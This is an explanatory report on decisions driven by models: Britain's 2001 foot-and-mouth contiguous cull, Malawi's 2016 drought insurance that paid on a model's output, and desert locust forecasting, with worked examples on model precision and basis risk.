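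Mansley's comparison of regions is more direct evidence, and the best the critics have. In north Cumbria, which had about 700 infected premises, officials did not carry out the contiguous cull, and half of the premises kept their stock. He reports that the epidemic there still followed the same curve as in the rest of Great Britain. However, north Cumbria wasn't an untouched comparison area, because the 3-kilometre sheep cull took place there.

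Evidence also suggests that few of the neighbouring farms culled had the disease. In a 2009 paper, Tildesley and colleagues accepted later estimates that the share of pre-emptively culled farms with infection may have been as low as a few per cent. In the terms used for the locust map, being next to an infected farm was a flag with very low precision. Tests on sheep from the 3-kilometre cull also found few infected flocks. Mansley's 2004 paper lists two positive flocks out of 115, one only weakly positive, and the 2011 article counts just one.

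Some of the diagnoses that triggered culling were doubtful. From late March, vets confirmed cases on clinical signs alone, without waiting for laboratory results. The laboratory tested samples from 1,720 of the premises declared infected, and about 400 of them tested negative. Some of these farms may still have had the disease, because the virus could have gone by the time a vet took the sample. But if others never had it, their neighbours lost healthy animals because of a mistaken diagnosis.

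### The modellers' reply

The modellers answer that the epidemic would have been larger and longer without the cull. Tildesley and colleagues (2009) used a later version of the Keeling model to simulate the epidemic repeatedly from its actual starting conditions. They kept the other culls at 2001 levels and varied what happened to contiguous farms. Their farm figures include every farm that lost its animals, infected or not, so a cull that killed more stock than it saved would count as a failure.

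| Treatment of contiguous farms | Farms losing animals (95% interval) | Duration in days (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| What happened in 2001 | 10,598 | 220 |
| No contiguous cull | 13,145 (9,499 to 16,188) | 346 (229 to 529) |
| Partial cull, lowest-risk farms first | 11,405 (9,105 to 13,186) | 234 (142 to 345) |
| Partial cull, farms chosen at random | 10,413 (8,504 to 11,796) | 208 (138 to 325) |
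| All contiguous farms culled | 9,223 (7,525 to 11,040) | 195 (127 to 309) |

Tildesley and colleagues place the actual policy between the random and lowest-risk versions. Going by the model's averages, the contiguous cull reduced the number of farms losing animals by 13% to 21% and shortened the epidemic by about four months. These estimates are highly uncertain. The actual total of 10,598 farms is well within the model's range for an epidemic with no contiguous cull, though the actual duration is just outside the corresponding range.

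These benefits are much smaller than the one the modellers often cite. The University of Warwick's *Impact*, a web page about the group's work, says that more than three times as many farms would have been affected if Britain had culled only the animals on infected premises. That scenario leaves out the slaughter of dangerous contacts as well as the contiguous cull. Slaughtering dangerous contacts was part of stamping out, and the critics support it, so the comparison gives little evidence about whether Britain also needed the contiguous cull.

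The Carlisle control centre, which covered north Cumbria, dealt with 891 infected premises, far more than any other centre, and had the lowest rate of culling on contiguous farms and dangerous contacts. Tildesley and fellow modellers think that too little culling, aimed too often at small sheep farms, made the epidemic there worse. Mansley thinks the area did no worse for having skipped the contiguous cull. But Carlisle may have culled fewer neighbouring farms because it had so many infected ones to deal with, in which case the comparison is not evidence of the cull's effect.

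The reliability of the simulations depends partly on how well the model reproduces the real epidemic. In the 2008 paper, Tildesley and colleagues started the model from the state of the epidemic on 23 February, reconstructed from later case reports, and ran it to the end. It put 92% of farms in the right category of infected, culled or unaffected. As with the locust map, most of the correct predictions were for unaffected places. The model identified only 12% of the farms that reported infection, and about 11% of the farms it marked as infected were infected. That is still about ten times better than picking farms at random, since only about 1% of livestock farms had the disease.

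The modellers point out that two runs of the same model agreed on only 13.5% of infected farms. They argue that the model did almost as well as any model could, because so much of the spread was due to chance. This is a reasonable defence of using it to compare national policies, but not of using it to decide which farms to cull. Because the modellers had fitted it to the regional totals for 2001, its match with those totals is not independent evidence that it could predict the effects of an untried policy.

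Modellers have described the accuracy of farm-level predictions differently to different audiences. *Wrong, but Useful* (Christley, Mort and colleagues, 2013) compares two documents that share an author. A scientific paper says that a model could in many cases predict exactly which farms would become infected. A report on the government's use of modelling, published a year later, describes farm-level results as having "limited utility".

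On this evidence, the contiguous cull probably prevented some infections, but it is uncertain whether it saved more farms than it emptied. The modellers' estimate that it did is plausible, but it depends on a model of the epidemic without the cull, and north Cumbria, the closest real example, does not clearly support it.

### Data that could settle the dispute

The most useful data would come from contiguous farms that kept their animals. If many of them later developed the disease, the cull was removing a real danger. If hardly any did, its main benefit could only have been to reduce the density of livestock farms. Vets may have spared the farms that looked safest, so researchers would have to compare farms of similar size, species and distance from infection. For the same reason, farms where the farmer successfully resisted the cull would be more informative than farms that a vet had judged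 safe.

Tests on the slaughtered animals would have shown how many contiguous farms were infected before their animals showed signs. But the laboratory was already struggling with the samples it had, and its method could take two to four days. A vet who waited for a result would often have missed the 48-hour deadline. Faster tests existed, but Donaldson explains that the laboratory's contract required it to use the internationally prescribed ones.

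Mansley lists what vets should record on each infected farm, including the age of the oldest blisters, which shows roughly when the disease arrived. With these dates, analysts can work out how many new infections each case was causing in each area. The dispute over timing is about which day this number fell below one. To judge the cull, analysts would also need to see whether the number fell faster after culling began in areas where officials culled animals on neighbouring farms than in areas where they did not. They would also have to allow for slaughter on infected farms becoming quicker in the same weeks.

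Mansley cites an analysis of Cumbria in which more than half of the virus's spread went beyond 1.5 kilometres, further than a cull of adjoining farms would reach. The National Audit Office found that from the second week the disease spread mainly over distances of less than 3 kilometres. Together, these findings suggest that a rule based on shared boundaries missed much of the local spread.

The clearest test of the cull would have been to start it in some districts a week or two before others, choosing the order at random. Ministers would have been very unlikely to agree to that in March 2001.

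### Whether the models were the only input

Modellers used the models to argue for a culling rule, and officials then chose the farms by applying that rule with maps and local knowledge of boundaries. Ministers could have relied only on the models when they adopted the rule, and officials could have relied only on a shared boundary when they decided which farms to cull.

The ministers also had evidence from earlier outbreaks, in Britain in 1967–68 and in Denmark in 1982, which had shown the value of killing animals quickly on infected farms. Even Donaldson accepted the 24-hour target. But he and Paul Kitching, the two Pirbright specialists on the science group, argued against the 48-hour one, though he recalls that for long periods they just watched while the modellers talked. The ministers therefore chose between experts who disagreed, rather than simply following a model. They may still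 have relied on the models too much, since nobody yet knew how often they were wrong.

Ministers did not always do what the modellers wanted. Donaldson says the science group unanimously favoured vaccinating 200,000 housed cattle in Cumbria and letting them live. The government dropped the idea after farmers and the food industry resisted it.

According to Christley and colleagues, King told a parliamentary inquiry that modelling could project "what the outcome would be" under various control scenarios. That left less room for doubt than a scientific paper about the same model, which says only that researchers can use it to explore the expected impact of different strategies. Members of Parliament heard about the projections much as the residents of Grand Forks had received their forecast, without a margin of error.

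The original rule left vets little room to spare neighbouring farms they thought were safe, but officials never applied it fully. Vets could spare part of a holding if they judged that it had not been exposed. From late April the ministry allowed exemptions for some cattle and rare breeds, after heavy press coverage of a calf found alive under carcasses in Devon led the public to demand that it be spared. In the 2008 simulations, two runs of the model could agree on more than 60% of the farms to be culled over short periods, but the model matched only 20% to 25% of the real choices, which also suggests that people were using their judgement.

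These departures from the rule may have done harm. Tildesley and colleagues estimate that officials' poor choice of contiguous farms added 1,000 to 2,000 farms to the losses and up to a month to the epidemic. Officials culled too many small sheep farms and spared too many cattle farms, which are more dangerous in the model. But this estimate depends on the model's definition of a dangerous farm, which leaves out things a vet at the farm would know, such as whether a herd is shut in a barn or a river runs between two fields.

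The modellers' own later calculations also gave little support for a uniform national rule. In simulated outbreaks starting in Devon, contiguous culling reduced the average number of farms losing animals from 1,029 to 469, but it raised the number from 30 to 32 in Surrey and from 28 to 29 in Norfolk. Tildesley and colleagues conclude that culling too little is a far greater risk than culling too much. That holds if the only measure is the number of farms losing animals, which leaves out farmers' distress and the public's willingness to keep cooperating.

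### Agreement between models that share data

Ministers might reasonably have been reassured that several teams of modellers told them the same thing, but how much depends on whether the teams could all have been wrong for the same reason. If three models have errors of similar size, and the correlation between the errors of any two is *r*, averaging the three is as useful as averaging 3 / (1 + 2*r*) independent models. That number is 3 when the errors are uncorrelated but only 1.15 when the correlation is 0.8, in which case the second and third models add little.

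Nobody has measured how correlated the models' errors were in 2001, but there are reasons to think the correlation was high. The teams were studying the same few weeks of one epidemic and depended on the ministry for information about it. If the list of farms was out of date or a vet had misdiagnosed a case, the error could enter every model. Tracing was also a weak point because, as Mansley notes, an infected farm often had several possible sources. If investigators tended to blame the nearest one, any model fitted to their records would exaggerate spread between neighbours, and therefore the benefit of culling neighbours' animals.

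The teams also met in the same room, daily at first. This would have helped them find mistakes in each other's work, but it made their conclusions less independent.

Agreement between models is more informative when their assumptions differ. The Imperial model ignored species and the Keeling model included them, yet work with both supported contiguous culling. Donaldson's objection about species is therefore not enough to overturn the recommendation. The objection about how virus output changes during an infection is harder to dismiss, because the later versions of the Keeling model also treat a farm as equally infectious throughout its infection. Tildesley and colleagues say the records from 2001 were too poor to reveal any change in infectiousness.

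The vets' observations and the models both drew on the same farm visits, so they were not fully independent either. But the vets also knew from earlier outbreaks and laboratory experiments how the virus behaves in each species. With that knowledge, they could have spotted an error in the 2001 data that a fourth model fitted to the same data would probably have missed.

### Vaccination and modelling after 2001

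European law in 2001 allowed emergency vaccination only as part of a stamping-out policy. The National Audit Office says the government began planning to vaccinate cattle in Cumbria and in Dumfries and Galloway, but could not get the support it needed from farmers, vets, retailers and food manufacturers. The University of Warwick says a technical reason for not vaccinating was that tests could not easily tell a vaccinated animal from an infected carrier, a problem it says newer methods have solved.

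The ministry's interim contingency plan of March 2002 included vaccination, and by 2009 Tildesley and colleagues expected the government to consider vaccinating in any future outbreak. Their simulations favour combining vaccination with culling on infected farms and dangerous contacts. Adding a contiguous cull tends to increase losses, because it would often kill animals that vaccination had already made unlikely to catch the disease. However, the vaccine takes time to work, so vets have to give it before the virus arrives.

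After the epidemic, an inquiry by the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, concluded that it is "not satisfactory to rely on the development of models during an outbreak" (quoted by Donaldson). Researchers have since had time to develop models between outbreaks. *Context matters*, a 2019 study of how to adapt control measures as an outbreak unfolds, still uses a farm-by-farm model based on Keeling's.

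Foot-and-mouth disease returned to Surrey in 2007, and the Warwick group developed a method to help with that outbreak. It estimates each day how likely each farm is to have an undetected infection. The group says the method is meant to direct surveillance, so that vets can examine animals on the farms with the highest estimates.

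## Malawi's 2016 drought insurance: a model as the only trigger for payment

In 2015 the government of Malawi bought drought insurance that paid out based solely on a computer model's output. A severe drought followed, and a government committee estimated that 6.5 million people would not have enough to eat. The model estimated that the drought had affected about 20,000 people, so the insurer paid nothing. After months of investigation the insurer changed its position, and the government received $8.1 million in January 2017.

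Ordinary insurance pays for a loss after someone has assessed it, such as the cost of repairs after a house fire. Parametric insurance pays according to an index, such as rainfall or wind speed, that the insurer and the customer agree on in advance. If the index passes a threshold, the insurer pays an amount set by a formula. Under the contract, nothing else affects the payment, including the customer's actual loss. The money can arrive quickly because no assessor has to visit, and the customer cannot get more by exaggerating the damage.

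### The policy and its formula

Malawi bought its insurance from African Risk Capacity, which the African Union set up in 2012 to help its members prepare for disasters and pay for the response. e-Pact's *Independent Evaluation of the African Risk Capacity (ARC)* (2017), which British aid funded, gives Malawi's premium as $4.7 million in one passage and $4.8 million in another. The policy covered the growing season from October 2015 to April 2016 and could pay up to $30 million. Malawi chose cover for droughts severe enough to occur about once in five years.

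The insurer's software, Africa RiskView, starts with satellite estimates of rainfall. *The wrong model for resilience* (Reeves, 2017), a critical report for the charity ActionAid, describes the next steps. For each ten-day period, the software calculates whether a reference crop, which in Malawi was maize, had enough water. It compares the result in each district with the median of the previous five seasons. Where the crop fell short, the software uses fixed data on the population's vulnerability, with no count of hungry people at any stage, to estimate how many people the drought has affected and then what it would cost to help them.

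According to Reeves, Malawi's policy would start to pay once the modelled cost passed $58.58 million, which corresponded to 1.39 million people. The insurer would pay about 27% of the cost above that threshold, up to the $30 million limit. The threshold figures imply a cost of about $42 a person. If the cost per person is constant, the payments would be as follows.

| People affected, according to the model | Modelled cost of helping them | Payment to Malawi |
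|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | $0.8 million | nothing |
| 1.39 million | $58.6 million | nothing |
| 2 million | $84 million | $7 million |
| 3 million | $126 million | $18 million |
| 6.5 million | $274 million | $30 million (the limit) |

The government later estimated that its whole response to the food crisis would cost $395 million. Even the maximum payment would have covered less than 8% of that.

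### From 4 million people to 20,000

The rains started late, and long dry spells followed. By mid-season the model's estimate had risen to 2 million or 4 million people affected (e-Pact gives both figures). Several weeks of heavy rain then lowered the estimate to about 20,000. In April 2016 the president declared a state of emergency. The Malawian officials who worked with the insurer refused to sign its end-of-season report because they could see that crops had failed.

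The figure of 6.5 million came in May from the Malawi Vulnerability Assessment Committee, whose surveys involve United Nations agencies. The two estimates measured different things. The committee counted everyone who would be short of food for any reason, and 2.8 million people had already been short the year before, after floods and an earlier drought. The insurance covered only the effects of that season's drought, so even a perfect model might have given a figure well below 6.5 million. But this difference in scope can hardly explain why the committee's estimate was 300 times the model's. Reeves reports that the model had also placed all the affected people in two central districts, while the committee found that the south was worst hit.

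In April and May, the insurer's staff visited three districts with Malawian officials and found that the model's estimate did not match what had happened there. They took this evidence seriously, but the contract gave them no way to act on it.

The insurer then commissioned researchers at a university in Lilongwe, who surveyed five districts in May and the whole country in August and September. They found that many farmers had switched to maize that matures in about 90 days, while the model assumed a crop that takes 120 to 140 days. The faster maize was flowering during a three-week dry spell, and the rain returned too late to save it. Slower maize might have recovered. Correcting this assumption raised the estimate of people affected from about 20,000 to 2 million.

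On 14 November African Risk Capacity (2016) announced that it had issued an amended policy and would pay about $8.1 million. Six days earlier the World Bank (2016), which has no automatic trigger for payment, had approved $174 million for drought relief and recovery in Malawi. The insurance money arrived in January, and the government planned to spend $2.4 million on cash transfers, $2.6 million on beans and other pulses for food distribution, and $3.1 million on restocking the national grain reserve.

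### How much the maize explains

African Risk Capacity maintains that the model worked as designed and that the data were out of date. e-Pact concluded that the outdated data, which specified the wrong type of maize, were probably a significant cause of the error but not the only one. The Lilongwe survey found low yields in both fast- and slow-maturing maize, and 53% of farmers said that high temperatures had made the dry spells worse. The model did not include temperature.

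Reeves describes a closed-door presentation in which the insurer's staff listed further weaknesses. One was that the model compared 2015–16 with the previous five seasons. Most of those had been dry, so the model treated only two districts as unusually dry. The presenters called the result a "perfect storm", in which errors that usually cancel out had all gone in the same direction.

The government had helped cause the change in crops. It was expecting El Niño, a warming of the Pacific that often brings drought to southern Africa, so it advised farmers to plant fast-maturing maize and gave free seed to about 1.8 million people. The forecast had changed what farmers planted, which made the insurance model wrong. The officials helping to set up that model could have noticed the problem if anyone had compared it with the seed programme's records.

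Before Malawi bought the policy, African Risk Capacity had shown officials that the model would have triggered payments in past droughts, but that test could not show that farmers had since changed their crops. The model's results for recent seasons were also less reassuring. According to the insurer's own calculations, cited by Reeves, Malawi would have received $15.6 million if it had bought the policy a year earlier, when far fewer people needed food aid.

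Some Malawian specialists told e-Pact they had not been ready to recommend the model, because its rainfall figures did not match weather-station records closely enough. Others said the group had reached a consensus. If the doubters are right, the government relied too heavily on the model when it signed the contract, before any drought began.

### ActionAid's criticism and the insurer's reply

Reeves objects that African Risk Capacity sold a policy with no procedure for reviewing a wrong result. A senior official told ActionAid that the insurer had at first refused to reconsider. In September a newspaper quoted the finance minister as saying that the two sides had agreed on $4 million. Reeves thought this suggested bargaining. African Risk Capacity denies that it negotiated, and says that it corrected the data, that its members unanimously approved the change to the policy, and that the formula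 then produced the payment.

The $8.1 million supports the insurer's account, since it is close to what the policy's terms give for 2 million people. But Reeves is right that the trigger was no longer automatic. The insurer changed an assumption after the harvest results were known, and it had to choose which of several weaknesses to correct. A longer comparison period, for example, would probably have raised the estimate further.

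### Basis risk

Basis risk is the gap between the loss a model estimates and the actual loss. It can favour the customer, when the insurer pays although losses are small, or harm the customer, as it did in Malawi.

Suppose a country has a severe drought in 4 years out of 20, and each drought costs it $40 million. Its policy pays $20 million whenever the model indicates a drought, which also happens in 4 years out of 20. In three of those years the drought is real, and in the other it is a false alarm. The premium is $6 million a year, or $1.50 for each $1 the insurer pays out on average. Reeves says Clarke and Hill used the same ratio in a cost-benefit study for African Risk Capacity.

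| Type of year | Number of years | Cost to an uninsured country | Cost to the insured country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drought, and the insurer pays | 3 | $40 million | $26 million |
| Drought, and the insurer does not pay | 1 | $40 million | $46 million |
| No drought, but the insurer pays | 1 | nothing | a gain of $14 million |
| No drought and no payment | 15 | nothing | $6 million |

The model is right in 18 years out of 20, but insurance still makes the country's worst year worse, because the country has paid the premium and receives nothing. People buy insurance mainly to protect themselves in their worst years, so a few missed droughts can remove much of its value, even if the total payments are exactly what the insurer promised.

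Clarke and Hill concluded that insurance is the wrong way to pay for losses that happen about every five years, and that a regular budget is cheaper. African Risk Capacity answers that many governments run deficits and cannot leave savings untouched. Both points seem right, so the choice for each country depends on whether its finance ministry would keep savings for a drought.

When insurance does not pay out, countries can also give up coverage that would have helped them later. Neither Malawi nor Kenya renewed for 2016–17. Kenya had paid $9 million a year for two years and received nothing. It then suffered a drought for which the policy would have paid, according to e-Pact. Malawi eventually rejoined, and the payouts it has since received include $14.2 million, reported in COVER's *The African Risk Capacity Group and the African Development Bank* (2022), and $3.4 million, reported in The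 Southern African Times' *Malawi Receives US$3.3 Million Insurance Payout from ARC to Address Drought Impacts* (2025).

### Why pay automatically at all

Without a trigger, somebody has to decide that a crisis is bad enough to pay for. That person has good reasons to wait, since the evidence will be clearer next month, other ministries want the money, and a false alarm would be embarrassing. Donors are also tempted to wait, and early warnings of desert locusts drew too little funding. Meanwhile, families eat less and sell their animals, which leaves them poorer long after the drought ends (Oxford Policy Management, 2025).

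With a trigger, ministers and donors commit the money and agree on what it will buy before anyone knows who will benefit, so they cannot delay later because an election is near or the affected region votes for the opposition. The trigger also protects whoever is paying, because a government that could increase the payout it receives by reporting more hungry people would have an incentive to do so.

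This worked in Mauritania, which paid about $1.4 million for cover in 2014 and received about $6.3 million in January 2015 after a very poor rainy season. The government gave rice and oil to 50,000 households from April to July, and people e-Pact interviewed called the response the country's fastest ever. In Bangladesh in July 2024, the UN's emergency fund released $6.2 million within 16 minutes of a flood warning, according to Alhassan on the disaster-prevention site PreventionWeb. The fund and its partners reached about 430,000 people within five days.

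Help can still be slow after an automatic payment, because governments have to distribute the money. African Risk Capacity aims to reach the first household within 120 days of paying a government, according to Oxford Policy Management's *Prospects for sustainable disaster insurance provision in Africa* (2023). Reeves says that two of the first three countries to receive payments missed this target.

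### Cash before the 2020 floods in Bangladesh

Anticipatory action goes further than Malawi's insurance by releasing money on a forecast, before the damage occurs. *The Importance of Being Early?* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2026) studies one of the first large attempts. In July 2020 the World Food Programme, the UN's food aid agency, sent money by mobile phone to 23,434 very poor households along the Jamuna River. Each received 4,500 taka, enough for about two weeks of food.

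The scheme had two triggers, both based on forecasts for one river gauge. The first required a better-than-even chance that the flow would exceed a one-in-five-year level for three days, with ten days' notice. When forecasts met this condition on 4 July, staff began phoning households to check their details. The second required a five-day forecast of water at least 0.85 metres above the official danger level. Forecasts met this condition on 11 July, and more than half of the households received their money three days later. On average, cash arrived a week before the flood peaked in the recipient's area, whereas similar aid had taken 100 days after the 2019 flood.

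The agency had contracted only one mobile-money company, bKash, so households on its lists without an active bKash account got nothing. Because Pople and colleagues could not assign the money at random, they compared 6,803 households selected for payment with 2,235 excluded ones. They surveyed both groups by phone 10 to 12 weeks later.

Children in the households selected for payment were 5% more likely to have eaten at least three meals the day before, and the adults interviewed reported 18.7% higher life satisfaction. In a later survey, these households were 62% less likely to recall going a whole day without food during the flood. They had been more likely to buy food in advance and to move people and animals to safety. The payment may have helped partly by acting as a warning.

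The main weakness is that families with a working account may have differed from the others in ways that nobody measured. The families with accounts had slightly more schooling, and the researchers had no data on either group's income or assets before the flood. About 12% of the comparison group said they had received the agency's cash, which would tend to make the measured effect too small.

The study compares early cash with no cash, so it cannot show that the same money would have done less good later. Adusumalli, Batmunkh and colleagues tested that in a randomized trial in Bangladesh and Nepal. Their results suggest that cash paid within days of a flood improves food security and mental well-being more than the same amount paid months later. But their early payments came after the flood, so the trial is stronger evidence for paying quickly than for paying on a forecast.

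The Bangladesh scheme also relied on an easier prediction. Forecasters had to predict the height of a river a few days ahead and could check the result at a gauge, while Africa RiskView had to estimate hunger from rainfall, using assumptions about crops, soil and poverty. A false alarm in Bangladesh would also have wasted little, because two weeks' food money is useful to a very poor family whether or not the river rises. The argument for acting on a forecast alone is much weaker when a false alarm means slaughtering a healthy herd.

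### Checks that need not delay payment

The easiest remedy is to check the model's assumptions before each season. African Risk Capacity says it now does this with every country it insures. In Malawi, asking seed suppliers a few questions might have been enough to catch the wrong assumption.

A second source of data can reveal remaining errors if it does not rely on the same assumptions as the first. Another rainfall model that assumed slow-maturing maize would have produced the same error. Satellite images of vegetation might have done better, because they could show failing crops whatever variety farmers had planted.

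A field audit can also be small if the suspected error is large. If the drought had affected only 20,000 of Malawi's roughly 17 million people, a random sample of 100 households would probably have included no affected household, compared with about 12 if it had affected 2 million. A real survey would need more households, because interviewers visit clusters of neighbouring villages, and farmers who knew that money was at stake might exaggerate their losses. Such a survey could have ruled out the figure of 20,000 by June, although it could not have settled whether Malawi was owed $7 million or $18 million.

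An audit is useful only if the contract allows the insurer to act on it. Reeves notes that schemes insuring individual farmers have needed a formal review and a reserve fund for droughts that the index misses. She would rather replace insurance like Malawi's, however, with a contingency fund that rich countries help to pay for. The insurer's backers have reason to worry that a review process would lead every disappointed government to appeal. Germany, one of the two main donors, said publicly that it did not want to set a precedent for negotiating payments. A contract could limit appeals by specifying what evidence counts and how soon the insurer must decide. If governments could appeal only when the model had triggered no payment, the review would never delay money that was already due. In the invented example above, covering the missed drought would add $1 million a year to average payments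 and, at the same ratio, $1.5 million to the premium.

Paying earlier makes such checks more important. The Feinstein International Center's *Anticipatory Insurance with African Risk Capacity* assesses a newer drought policy for Malawi and Zambia that is meant to pay before the worst effects. The insurer would base payouts on less of the season's rainfall data, so basis risk would probably rise.

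### AI in food-crisis warning

Africa RiskView applies fixed formulas and does not learn from data, but some experts now want AI to operate similar triggers. Swanson, Curtis and colleagues (2026) write in *Using AI to Fight World Hunger*, a think-tank report partly funded by Google's charitable arm, that AI can automate triggers so that pre-approved aid starts instantly. They also recommend that the people involved develop the models, triggers and safeguards together. In the University of Maryland's *AI Can Help Predict Food Crises, but Experts Advise Caution*, published in August 2026, the university's researchers warn that forecasting famine with algorithms alone could lead to serious errors in conflict zones and places with little data.

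That warning fits what happened in Malawi, where the satellites measured the rain well enough but nobody had updated the information on crops. AI could help here if it combined rainfall with market prices and images of the fields, but it could also make mistakes harder to trace. Investigators in Malawi could change the maize setting, run the model again and see the estimate rise a hundredfold. A model that has learned from past crises may have no such setting. A government considering an insurance policy based on such a model should at least ask how the model performed in seasons that its developers had not used to build it.

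## Desert locusts, 2019 to 2026: forecasts, field surveys and spraying

The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) runs the international warning system for desert locusts. Governments use its forecasts mainly to decide where to send survey teams, and crews normally spray only where somebody has found locusts. A wrong forecast therefore does less harm than in Malawi, where the model's output alone determined the payment. But survey teams may neglect places the forecast leaves out, and even a correct warning achieves little if nobody pays for a response.

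The desert locust lives in dry areas from West Africa to India. In most years the adults are solitarious, meaning that they live scattered, and they do little damage. When good rain lets them multiply and crowd together, they become gregarious. The wingless young, called hoppers, then march in bands, and the adults fly in swarms. "Frontline" countries such as Sudan have regular breeding seasons and usually keep permanent locust teams, while "invasion" countries such as Kenya can go for decades without a swarm.

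### From rainfall to spraying

Suppose rain falls in February on a dry valley in southern Morocco. FAO's Desert Locust Information Service in Rome detects the rain in satellite estimates, and a few weeks later its vegetation maps show the valley turning green. Locusts lay their eggs in damp soil and the hoppers need plants to eat, so the valley is a possible breeding site, but the images do not show whether any locusts are there.

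FAO's web page *Desert Locust Information Service (Rome)* explains that the service's forecaster compares survey reports with weather data, satellite images and similar episodes in records going back to 1930. The service publishes a monthly bulletin with a forecast for the next six weeks. It also sends urgent warnings directly to the countries concerned, suggesting what to do, when and where. FAO says the accuracy of its forecasts depends partly on the forecasters' experience and intuition. This makes the forecasts hard to test, because nobody can rerun a person's intuition on old data.

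Morocco's locust centre then sends a team to the valley. The officers use a system called eLocust3 to record the locusts' density and life stage, the state of the vegetation and their own GPS position. The system sends their report by satellite to the national centre and FAO in Rome. (FAO has since introduced a tablet called eLocust4.) At the national centre, an information officer loads the report into a mapping system and validates it, for instance by checking the coordinates. If the team has found a dense group of hoppers, managers can send a vehicle or an aircraft to spray it.

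After spraying, someone should return to check whether the locusts died. FAO (2022), the last of three reports evaluating the agency's response to a major locust upsurge in 2020 and 2021, recommends collecting data before and after treatment. Biopesticides, which contain a fungus that infects locusts, kill more slowly than chemicals, so a crew that returns too soon may find the swarm still alive and spray it again.

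Each source of information answers a different part of the officer's question.

| Source | What it can estimate | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite rainfall and vegetation | Where locusts could breed | Whether any locusts are there |
| Development model | When eggs will hatch and hoppers will grow wings | Whether locusts have laid eggs, and how many |
| Wind model | Where a swarm may fly, or where it came from | Whether the swarm will take off, and how many locusts it contains |
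| Field survey | Presence, density and life stage at the places visited | What is happening everywhere else |

The development model can be worked through by hand. FAO's web page *Models* gives standard times of 10 to 14 days for eggs to hatch and 24 to 36 days for hoppers to develop. If locusts lay eggs in the valley on 1 March, hoppers should appear between 11 and 15 March and grow wings between 4 and 20 April, so the officer has about three weeks to find and spray them before they can fly away. The dates may be wrong in an unusually warm winter or spring, because the model relies largely on long-term average temperatures.

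Forecasters use a wind model from the US weather agency NOAA for adults already flying. They enter the date and place of a sighting, and optionally flying times and heights, and the model traces the swarm's likely path up to 15 days forwards or backwards. If the sighting is wrong, the whole path will be wrong. The UK Met Office adapted a second model, called NAME, to estimate swarm movements a week ahead, and FAO describes its use as experimental.

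### What 83% accuracy measures

Yusuf and colleagues (2024), in *A Geospatial Approach to Predicting Desert Locust Breeding Grounds in Africa*, trained neural networks on FAO's records of locust observations to predict breeding sites directly. Some of the networks used climate and environmental data, while others used satellite images. The best was Prithvi, a general-purpose model for satellite images that the researchers adapted to the task. It correctly classified 83% of the test locations as breeding grounds or not.

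A model's precision, the share of the places it marks that really are breeding grounds, can be much lower than that figure. Suppose a model is right about 83% of breeding grounds and 83% of other places, and that 20 of the 1,000 squares in a stretch of desert are breeding grounds. The model will mark about 17 of the 20, along with about 167 of the other 980, so its precision is only about 9%.

Such a map could still be useful for planning surveys. A survey team that followed it would find breeding in one of every 11 marked squares, compared with one in 50 if it chose squares at random. But a crew that sprayed every marked square without a survey would waste more than nine-tenths of its pesticide.

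In December 2024, researchers at the University of Cambridge, working with the Met Office and FAO's former chief locust forecaster, published *A framework for modelling desert locust population dynamics and large-scale dispersal* (Retkute et al., 2024). Their model simulates the locusts' life cycle and their flight on the wind. It does not sort locations into two categories, so the 83% figure doesn't apply to it. A natural test would be to start the model from one week's sightings and compare its predictions with the sightings from the next week. But if the model predicts a swarm where nobody surveyed, the lack of a sighting does not show that the prediction was wrong.

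### Survey records and invented absences

Breeding-site models have a related problem with their training data. They need examples of both breeding grounds and other places, but most public locust records contain only sightings. Researchers therefore invent "pseudo-absences", locations they treat as free of locusts although nobody has checked. They usually pick these points at random, keeping a minimum distance from known sightings.

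Pseudo-absences, which are locations assumed to have no breeding locusts, can bias a model if survey teams visit only some parts of the region. For example, a map might have 900 squares, of which 300 are near a road and 600 are too remote to survey. If locusts breed in one square in ten in both areas, there are 30 breeding sites near roads and 60 in the remote area. Teams survey all the squares near roads and report the 30 sites there. A researcher then picks 30 pseudo-absences at random from the whole map, of which about 10 will be near roads and 20 in the remote area.

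A model trained on these 60 points could learn that locusts breed near roads. That rule classifies all 30 sightings and 20 of the 30 pseudo-absences correctly, an accuracy of 83%. Yet it is useless for finding locusts, and it would miss all 60 remote breeding sites. About two of the 20 remote pseudo-absences would actually be breeding sites, so correctly predicting breeding there would count as an error.

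The numbers are made up to match the published score and are not evidence that Prithvi learned anything like this. But an accuracy score from data with the same gaps cannot rule it out. Satellite images could also give a model indirect clues about access, such as fields and villages.

In an earlier paper, Yusuf and colleagues (2021) found that model performance depended on how pseudo-absences were chosen. Logistic regression, a simple statistical method, performed best when the absence points came from environments unlike those where people had seen locusts. Choosing points this way may produce a better model, but it can also make the test easier. Survey teams need to tell valleys with locusts from valleys without them, which is harder than telling a green valley from bare rock.

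The survey records have large gaps. FAO (2020), the evaluation's first report, says that Ethiopia, Somalia and Yemen had let their survey capacity decline before 2019 because of insecurity, lack of money or changed priorities, and had stopped regular surveys. FAO (2021), the second report, says that teams in Sudan surveyed parts of Darfur that nobody had surveyed for 15 years. Insecurity also limited surveys in Pakistan's breeding areas along the borders with Iran and India. A model trained on such records could underestimate breeding in places that officials rarely visit.

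If agencies then send teams only where the model predicts breeding, the new records will have the same gaps as the old ones. Agencies could avoid this by sending a few teams to places the model rates as unlikely and keeping the reports of visits that found nothing. Those reports would replace the invented absences with real ones. Researchers could also leave all of one country's records out of a model's training, then test the model on them.

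### The warning of 2019

FAO correctly warned about desert locusts but raised too little money, which may have been the most expensive failure of these years. Its forecasters had tracked a growing risk since 2018. That December, FAO raised its alert for the central region, which includes Yemen, to "threat", the third of four levels, and in October 2019 it did the same for the Horn of Africa.

In mid-2019 the commission that coordinates locust control in the central region asked for $3 million, mainly for work in Yemen, Ethiopia, Somalia and Eritrea, but failed to raise the money. The commission has an emergency fund but, unlike its counterpart in West Africa, does not fill it in advance. It has to ask member countries for contributions once a threat is already growing.

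Desert locust swarms reached Ethiopia in late 2019, and the upsurge became the worst in 25 years. FAO launched a global appeal in January 2020, and FAO and its partners eventually raised over $243 million. That sum covered surveys and spraying as well as cash, seed and animal feed for affected families, so it overstates the cost of locust control.

Nobody can show that $3 million in 2019 would have prevented the upsurge. War made it difficult to work in Yemen, whatever the budget, and Ethiopia had no independent locust unit to spend the money. But $3 million is 1.2% of the $243 million cost of the later response. Counting that cost alone, the earlier spending would have been worthwhile if it had cut the chance of needing the response by 1.2 percentage points.

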